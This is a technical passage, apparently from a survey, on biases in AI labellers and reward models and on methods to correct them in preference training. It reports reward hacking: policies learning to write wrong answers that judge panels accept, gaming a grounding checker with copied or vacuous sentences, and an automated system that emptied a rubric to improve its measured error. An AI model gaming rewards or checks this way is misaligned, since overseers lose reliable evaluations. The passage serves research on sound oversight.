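Another method guarantees a limit on a bias's effect without identifying its cause. In *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026), the program makes random changes that should not matter, such as reformatting one answer, and measures how far the labeller's scores move. It then pulls all the scores towards a central value and adds a little random noise. The adjusted scores satisfy

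probability that such a change moves the scores by more than τ ≤ δ

Here τ (tau) is the largest movement the developer will tolerate and δ (delta) is the accepted chance of exceeding it.

Pulling the scores together is the essential step, because the proof allows any amount of noise up to a maximum, and less noise gives more useful scores. In the standard version, τ must be larger than the typical score movement multiplied by √(2/δ), which is about 14 for δ = 0.01. If reformatting typically moves a score by 0.3 points and the developer tolerates 0.5, the program must shrink the spread of the scores to less than 12% of the original.

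The guarantee covers only the batch of answers and the kinds of change that the developer tested, plus unknown biases whose effects are no larger than those of the tested changes. It doesn't make the labeller's verdicts correct. Feuer and colleagues tested the method with four labellers on rankings of finished models on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 questions. The adjusted scores had a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings.

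This squeezing can work for ranking models because their order stays mostly the same, but in training, GRPO's rescaling would undo the squeezing. The added noise would remain and would be larger relative to the differences between the scores. To have the guarantee in training, a developer would need to limit the rewards after GRPO rescales them, which Feuer and colleagues did not test.

### When a correction moves the bias elsewhere

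All these corrections target particular features, but the features of an answer tend to vary together. Long answers may include more caveats, for instance, so changing the reward for length can also change how confident the policy sounds. Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for cases where correcting one bias leads training to change another irrelevant feature and the true reward does not improve.

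An illustration with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a reward gives a weight of 0.5 to length and 0.3 to confidence, and neither feature makes an answer better. Under the starting policy, both features follow a normal distribution with variance 1, and their correlation is −0.5, so longer answers tend to sound less confident. For normal distributions, training to the optimum moves the averages without changing the spread. With β = 1 in this example, the shift is:

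shift in averages = covariance matrix × weights / β

For the two features, this gives:

- length: 1 × 0.5 + (−0.5) × 0.3 = 0.35
- confidence: (−0.5) × 0.5 + 1 × 0.3 = 0.05

Now the developer removes the weight on length. The shift in length becomes −0.15, so answers end up slightly shorter than at the start. The shift in confidence rises from 0.05 to 0.30. The reward for confidence hasn't changed, but the reward for length had favoured long, cautious answers, which kept confidence down.

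Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by what happens to the true reward and to the other biases after training.

| True reward | No other bias changes | Another bias changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Overcorrection can happen because the correction is too strong, in which case a weaker one may fix it. It can also happen because the feature carried real information about quality, as length often does, and then a weaker correction may not help. Whether a correction works can also depend on the data used to estimate it, so the same method might succeed with human labels and fail with labels from a language model.

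The definition counts any change in another bias as redirection, even a reduction. A correction that also reduced overconfidence would therefore not count as a clean success, although a developer would probably welcome it.

### Why a fixed test set can't reveal substitution

The usual test scores a fixed set of answers with the corrected reward and checks that length no longer predicts the score. The correction in the illustration passes because the weight on length is zero. The weight on confidence is still 0.3, so the test shows no sign of substitution. However, the correction's effect on a policy depends on how the features vary together in that policy's own answers, which aren't in the fixed set.

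The next table uses the same reward and correction with three different starting policies.

| Correlation between length and confidence | Shift in length, before and after the correction | Shift in confidence, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.35, then −0.15 | 0.05, then 0.30 |
| 0 | 0.50, then 0 | 0.30, then 0.30 |
| +0.5 | 0.65, then 0.15 | 0.55, then 0.30 |

The correction makes answers more confident in the first case, does not change their confidence in the second and makes them less confident in the third, but the results on the fixed set are identical each time. Lamparth and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. By changing only the starting policy, with the same reward, correction and test set, they obtain a success, a contaminated success, a substitution and an overcorrection. No score calculated from the fixed set can distinguish these four outcomes,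 even if it includes the true reward of every answer in the set, and more data of the same kind would not help.

This matters for the corrections described above because much of the evidence for them comes from fixed sets. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting preference learning and found that none reported enough to rule out substitution. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting. Another 12 showed that the trained or selected outputs improved but didn't measure a stated set of other biases, and the remaining 13 didn't measure the effect on true reward under the policy. The missing evidence doesn't mean those corrections failed.

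### A length penalty and an overconfident policy

To see whether substitution occurs in real training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO on scores from a Skywork reward model. They subtracted λ points from the score for every 100 tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran each setting four times. The table compares the runs at λ = 0 and λ = 8.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
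|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with free-form answers | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the policy became less accurate on TriviaQA and slightly more confident. Training without the penalty left both at the original model's level, so the penalty caused these changes. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered the correction a success. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

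The experiment is clear evidence of harm, but weaker evidence that the policy exchanged one bias for another. Average confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 15 points. Some of the lost accuracy may have come directly from the pressure to write less, which would be closer to overcorrection. Lamparth and colleagues favour the explanation that one bias replaced another, because a length penalty discourages hedging and reward models tend to treat unhedged answers as confident.

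They also collected 14,375 answers from eight current models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a personal dispute. The sycophantic answers, which took the person's side, were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for differences between models and prompts. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophantic answers under some policies, although it did not measurably do so in the Llama experiment.

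### A penalty on copying

*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) describes a similar problem in models that answer questions from retrieved passages. The reward credits any sentence that a checker can't reject, so a model can easily raise its reward by copying sentences from a passage. Under plain GRPO, the share of copied text nearly doubled by halfway through training, and answers shrank from 74 words to 14. The reward reached 98.9, but the share of answers that exactly matched the reference fell from 45.5% to 27.6%.

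Adding a penalty for copying cut the copied share to 11.8%, but the policy then filled its answers with vacuous sentences that said too little for the checker to reject. Its vacuous share was 67.4%. A policy trained by DPO on pairs matched for copying had a lower vacuous share, 21.5%, but its copied share was still 44.9%. Copied and vacuous sentences exploit the same weakness in the checker, so a policy penalized for one can still use the other. GRPO makes this worse because it gives one adjusted reward to the whole answer, so the empty sentences in a high-scoring answer become more likely along with the good ones.

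### Measuring several features after training

Lamparth and colleagues prove that a developer can distinguish the outcomes by measuring the true reward and the other biases on what the policy writes after training, with and without the correction. Their practical version has four parts:

- Use the corrected reward for a short training run, or to select the best of several answers from a policy.
- Measure at least length, confidence and sycophancy on the resulting answers, as well as correctness.
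- Repeat the test with at least two starting policies from different model families.
- Compare the spread of the rewards before and after the correction.

The last check matters because a correction can change the size of the rewards without changing which answer scores higher. If it halves every difference between rewards, the effect is the same as doubling the KL coefficient β, and the policy changes less. Bias may then appear to fall only because training was weaker. GRPO's rescaling removes this uniform change, so the check is most relevant to methods that use the original scores.

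The proof assumes that the developer can measure the true reward. On open-ended tasks, this requires reliable human judgments or another good measure of quality. The test also covers only the features on the list. If Lamparth and colleagues had measured length and sycophancy but not confidence, they would have found the loss of accuracy but missed the change in confidence that came with it.

A developer can extend the list as new habits appear. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) does this with penalties that a labeller checks on each response. Before a penalty is added, a model given another prompt compares it with those already on the list and rejects it if they overlap, because overlapping penalties would punish the same behaviour several times. This keeps the list short, but each new penalty could redirect training, so the developer has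 to measure the policy again after adding it.

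## Adding other judges, fixed checks and human labels

A second source of judgement removes the first one's errors only if it tends to be wrong about different answers. Suppose three labellers each accept 40% of wrong answers, and an answer earns a reward only if all three accept it. If their errors are independent, the panel accepts 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% of wrong answers.

Labellers rarely err independently, because the same features make an answer convincing to all of them. Suppose a third of the wrong answers look convincing. Each labeller accepts those 90% of the time and the other wrong answers 15% of the time, so each still accepts 40% of wrong answers overall. The panel accepts 24.5% of wrong answers, nearly four times the rate if their errors were independent. If training makes all of the policy's wrong answers convincing, the panel accepts 72.9% of them.

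Requiring unanimity also makes the panel reject more right answers. If each labeller independently rejects 5% of them, the panel rejects 14%. A majority vote would reject under 1%, but it would accept 35% of wrong answers even if the labellers' errors were independent.

### How similar models' mistakes are

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models' mistakes overlap. They gave pairs of models the same multiple-choice questions and calculated how often the two would pick the same option if each chose according to its own probabilities. They then corrected for the agreement that accuracy alone produces:

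chance agreement = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) / (number of options − 1)

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give the correct option. If both are 0.8 and each question has four options, chance agreement is 65.3%. If the models actually agree 75% of the time, their similarity is 0.28. A similarity of zero means they agree no more than unrelated models of the same accuracy would.

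The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. On both test sets, the mistakes of more accurate models were more alike. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. The models date from early 2025 or earlier, and the study measured mistakes in answering questions, not in judging answers.

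In a further experiment, nine labellers marked free-form answers by 39 models without seeing the correct answers, and they gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The correlation between marks and similarity was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the labeller, after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

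### Panels tested in training

Zhou's policies learned to write wrong answers that their labeller accepted. Zhou had labellers from three model families mark the same policies' answers. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers accepted in the run with the least inflation. The last row is the product of the three individual rates.

| Labeller | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
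| Qwen3-4B | 65.1 | 90.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0 | 56.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4 | 91.8 |
| Panel, all three must accept | 43.8 | 55.2 |
| Panel if errors were independent | 23.9 | 47.2 |

Before training, the panel accepted wrong answers at nearly twice the rate it would have if its labellers' errors had been independent. After training, each labeller accepted so many wrong answers that the panel would have accepted 47% of them even with independent errors. The panel was only slightly stricter than Llama alone both before and after training. Over three runs, it accepted an average of 65% of wrong answers after training.

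Using the panel's verdict as the reward made the problem worse. The share of wrong answers that all three labellers accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while true accuracy did not change. Qwen3-14B, a larger labeller not used in the training, also accepted more of the wrong answers (85%, up from 56%), so the policy had learned to produce wrong answers that labellers in general accept.

A panel did better on computer programs that no policy had yet optimised against it. It accepted 16% of the wrong programs, while its best member accepted 26%. The panel's rate was still 2.4 times the rate expected if its members made errors independently, and two of its three members were Qwen models.

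Yue and Vance tested whether a panel would prevent the opposite error, in which strict labellers rejected right answers about the capitals of former states and the policy stopped giving them. When one labeller rejected a right answer to a PopQA training question, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. If equally strict labellers had judged independently, the figure would have been roughly 45% to 62%. A majority vote of five labellers rejected ten or eleven of the twelve former-state answers in the training data. After training on that vote, the Qwen policy refused to give 85% of the former-state capitals it had known, and the Llama policy refused to give 95%. These losses were about as large as the worst losses under single labellers, so the vote gave no protection.

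### Why voting can't remove a shared signal

Zhou proves that this failure doesn't depend on the voting rule, under three assumptions:

- Each labeller's chance of accepting a wrong answer depends on one shared signal, how plausible the answer looks, and never falls as plausibility rises.
- For answers of the same plausibility, the labellers' remaining errors are independent.
- Changing one labeller's verdict from "reject" to "accept" never makes the panel reject an answer it would have accepted, and the panel accepts whenever every labeller does.

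To prove the result, we can assign each labeller a random number between 0 and 1 and have it accept an answer when that number is no higher than its acceptance probability. If the numbers stay fixed while the answer becomes more plausible, the acceptance probabilities cannot fall, so individual verdicts can change only from "reject" to "accept". By the third assumption, the same is true of the panel's verdict. The panel also accepts whenever all its members do, so its acceptance probability is at least the product of theirs. If three labellers each accept a very plausible wrong answer 95% of the time, any such panel accepts it at least 85.7% of the time.

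The proof allows a panel to be much better than its members on less plausible answers. It doesn't cover labellers that run the code or work out their own answer before comparing, because their verdicts depend on more than plausibility. It also assumes that the policy can find highly plausible wrong answers. The positive correlations between the labellers' verdicts are consistent with a shared signal, but they don't show that a single signal explains all the errors.

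### What panels can remove

Panels work better against biases that differ between labellers. In Soumik's tests, described earlier, the length scores were +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4 and −0.04 for GPT-4o. Averaging their verdicts would reduce the length bias to +0.08. Their scores for markdown formatting were +0.76, +0.68 and +0.10, so the same panel would still have a formatting bias of +0.51.

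In *CoEval*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) found that length biases cancelled in this way in a system that ranks finished models. They also excluded labellers from the same company as the model under test, which removes direct self-preference. Some indirect favouritism may remain, since preference leakage can occur whenever a model has learned from a labeller's text. Which labellers were on the panel mattered more than how many there were, and adding labellers that agreed poorly with the others could make the panel less reliable.

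One version of CoEval weights each labeller by its agreement with the rest of the panel. This method needs no answer key to remove a labeller that answers at random. But if most of the panel makes the same systematic error, the method also gives the least weight to the one labeller that avoids it.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a way to give a panel of labellers information they may lack. Before they compare two answers, a program finds similar pairs that people have already labelled and adds them to the prompt. This can correct an error the labellers share if the human-labelled examples include the kind of case where it occurs.

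### Fixed checks

A fixed check applies an explicit rule, so a persuasive style can't influence it. *HRLAIF*, a 2024 paper from Tencent, is an early example of adding correctness checks to AI feedback. When GPT-3.5 labelled pairs of answers for training, its choices matched human judgement only 48% of the time on multiple-choice questions and 56% on mathematics. The researchers then had the language model compare each final answer with a standard one, and a fixed rule ranked right answers above wrong ones. The model judged the reasoning only when both answers were right, and two wrong answers produced no preference. Label accuracy rose to 82% on multiple-choice questions and 80% on mathematics.

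The checks also changed the trained policy. Training on the plain AI labels lowered the share of responses that human evaluators found satisfactory by 4.58 percentage points, while training with the improved labels raised it by 2.08 points. On the 240 test prompts, those changes are 11 fewer satisfactory responses and 5 more, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The improved method also included extra training on harmful prompts.

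*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes how an automated system can exploit a missing check. The system rewrote a labeller's instructions to bring its ratings of code closer to reference scores. In one early version, it replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder, after which the labeller stopped returning ratings and the program filled in a default score of 3. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because 3 was closer to typical human ratings than the labeller's 4s and 5s, so the system kept the empty rubric.

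In Wahi's later design, a language model reviews each proposed change, but it can't overrule a failed fixed check. The system reverses any change that lowers the measured pass rate. Over about 50 rounds, the system blocked or reversed 13 changes. The reviewer had approved six of these, including one that cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Wahi also plants test cases that no honest system can pass, so a perfect score reveals cheating. These examples come from rewriting prompts rather than training a model's weights, but a reward program could also let fixed checks and measured results override the model reviewer.

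Fixed checks require someone to describe the failure in advance, and the rule itself can be wrong. On the NQ-open question set, Yue and Vance's answer key compared text strings and rejected 37% to 39% of right answers, across all kinds of question. Llama policies trained with that key abstained on 70% of new questions. Four of six Qwen policies abstained on every question. When the researchers made those four answer, they were right 4% of the time, compared with 26% for the untrained model.

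### Sending selected items to people

Human labels cost far more than machine labels, so several methods ask people only about items the labeller probably got wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, first had GPT-4o label all the pairs and trained a reward model on its choices. They then calculated

margin = reward(chosen answer) − reward(rejected answer)

A large positive margin means the label fits the patterns in the rest of the data, while a negative one means it goes against them. The program reversed the labels with the most negative margins and sent the next group to people for labeling. It then trained a new reward model on the human labels and the high-margin machine labels, and repeated the process. With human labels for 6% to 7% of the data, accuracy on test pairs rose from 74.7% to 89.6% for assistant conversations and from 78.8% to 88.0% for summaries.

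The researchers also trained policies with DPO. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred each policy's output to the starting model's.

| Labels used | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus randomly chosen human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o plus targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Xu and colleagues think targeted labelling beat full human labelling because it left out noisy human labels. Some of its lead may also come from preferences that Claude and GPT-4o share.

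The method assumes that a labeller's mistakes go against its usual pattern, which is not true of a consistent bias. If GPT-4o nearly always preferred longer answers, the reward model would learn to favour length. Wrong labels in favour of long answers would then have high margins and never reach a person, while correct labels in favour of short answers would look suspicious, and the program might reverse them. As a safeguard, people check a sample of high-margin pairs amounting to less than 0.1% of the data, or fewer than 100 pairs in a set of 100,000. A random sample of 100 would miss a blind spot affecting 0.3% of the pairs about 74% of the time.

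Other systems pick out uncertain items for further review. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* proposes sending them to a stronger language model, while *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026), a study of e-commerce labelling, sends items to people when both quick and reasoned machine verdicts seem unreliable. Both approaches can miss mistakes the first judge makes confidently. Having people also label a random sample would give some chance of catching these.

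### Correcting many labels with a small human sample

A random sample of human labels can also be used to measure a labeller's average bias and subtract it, a method called prediction-powered inference. Suppose a labeller prefers the longer answer in 60% of 100,000 pairs. On 1,000 other pairs that people also label, the labeller prefers the longer answer 61% of the time and people do so 52% of the time. The measured bias is 9 points, so the corrected estimate for the large set is 51%. Pooling the 1,000 human labels with the 100,000 machine labels would give 59.9%, leaving almost all of the bias.

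The machine labels add less when the labeller disagrees with people more often. If they disagree on 15% of pairs, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for the 1,000 human labels alone.

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply this idea to DPO:

corrected loss = loss on the many AI labels − (loss with AI labels − loss with human labels, both on the human sample)

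If the answers in the human sample came from a different model, the method weights each pair by how much more likely the first model was to write those answers. These weights can become extreme for long answers. A 5% difference in probability per token compounds to a factor of about 17,000 over 200 tokens. In tests on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, the corrected policies came close to policies trained on all the available clean labels, though some of those labels came from models used in place of people. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports similar results for image generators, with the largest gains where the machine labels differed most from human preferences.

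This correction accounts for systematic bias, but it assumes that the human labels are right and that the human sample, after weighting, represents the rest of the data. It corrects averages better than narrow blind spots, because a category that makes up 0.3% of the data would have about three examples in a sample of 1,000. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most such methods also assume that earlier verdicts don't influence which items people label. Targeted selection breaks this assumption, so a developer can't treat the resulting labels as a random sample.

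Selecting informative pairs can also bring back a bias that an earlier correction had removed on average. Suppose a labeller favours lists by 10 points too much in practical guides and 10 points too little in essays. The errors cancel in an even mixture, but a selection with 80% guides has a net bias of 6 points towards lists. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates human preferences and the labeller's deviations together. Its method chooses pairs that separate the two and prioritises differences that would affect the policy. On Chatbot Arena data with 17 labellers, this reduced the average loss from choosing an imperfect policy by 29.1% compared with a similar method that ignored the overlap between preferences and deviations. The policies in this test were mathematical stand-ins, and the method works only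 if its chosen features can describe the labeller's bias.

### Losses that tolerate wrong labels

Another approach changes the training loss so that wrong labels do less damage. Most such losses assume random flips, in which each label has the same chance ε (epsilon) of being reversed, whatever the answers contain. If one answer truly wins a share p of comparisons, the recorded share is

w = (1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p)

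A correction can then recover the true win rate p from the observed win rate w, using p = (w − ε) / (1 − 2ε). With ε = 0.2, an observed win rate of 74% corrects to 90%.

The same correction makes a systematic bias worse. The labeller in the earlier example picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. The formula treats the 60% as a weakened preference and raises it to 67%, which increases the fitted reward gap from 0.405 to 0.693. At the optimum with β = 0.1, training would multiply the odds of the longer answer by about 1,000 instead of 58.

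Label smoothing instead makes every label less certain, so it weakens the useful signal along with the bias. With the same ε, it reduces the 60% preference to 56%, but also a deserved 90% preference to 74%.

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) limits how much near-certain preferences change the policy. DPO can overfit such preferences because its loss keeps rewarding a larger gap between the two answers. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), DPO was the most sensitive method to label noise. In a small human evaluation, an IPO policy trained on imperfect machine-made labels beat a policy trained on 50,000 original labels 76.2% of the time, while a DPO policy trained on the machine-made labels did worse than its counterpart trained on the original labels. IPO's limit can slow the growth of a bias, but it doesn't reverse the bias's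 direction.

### Biases of human labellers

Human labels are biased too. In the *HRLAIF* experiment, human evaluators who compared pairs of responses preferred the policy trained on plain AI labels to the starting model, mainly for its style. But they found fewer of the trained policy's responses satisfactory, because more of them were incorrect or less truthful. More human comparisons of the same kind would have reinforced the labeller's preference for style. Zhou cites earlier research showing that people sometimes prefer convincing answers to correct ones, and that training on human feedback can teach a policy to mislead its evaluators.

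People also disagree about matters of fact. When Yue and Vance had three crowdworkers check each of 200 short factual answers, their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.53. The majority vote was still useful. It confirmed 44 of the 52 answers that, according to a separate audit by Claude, the answer key had wrongly rejected. Human labels are therefore most useful as a correction when people have the time, knowledge and instructions to check what the labeller misses, such as whether a claim is true, rather than only choose the answer they prefer.
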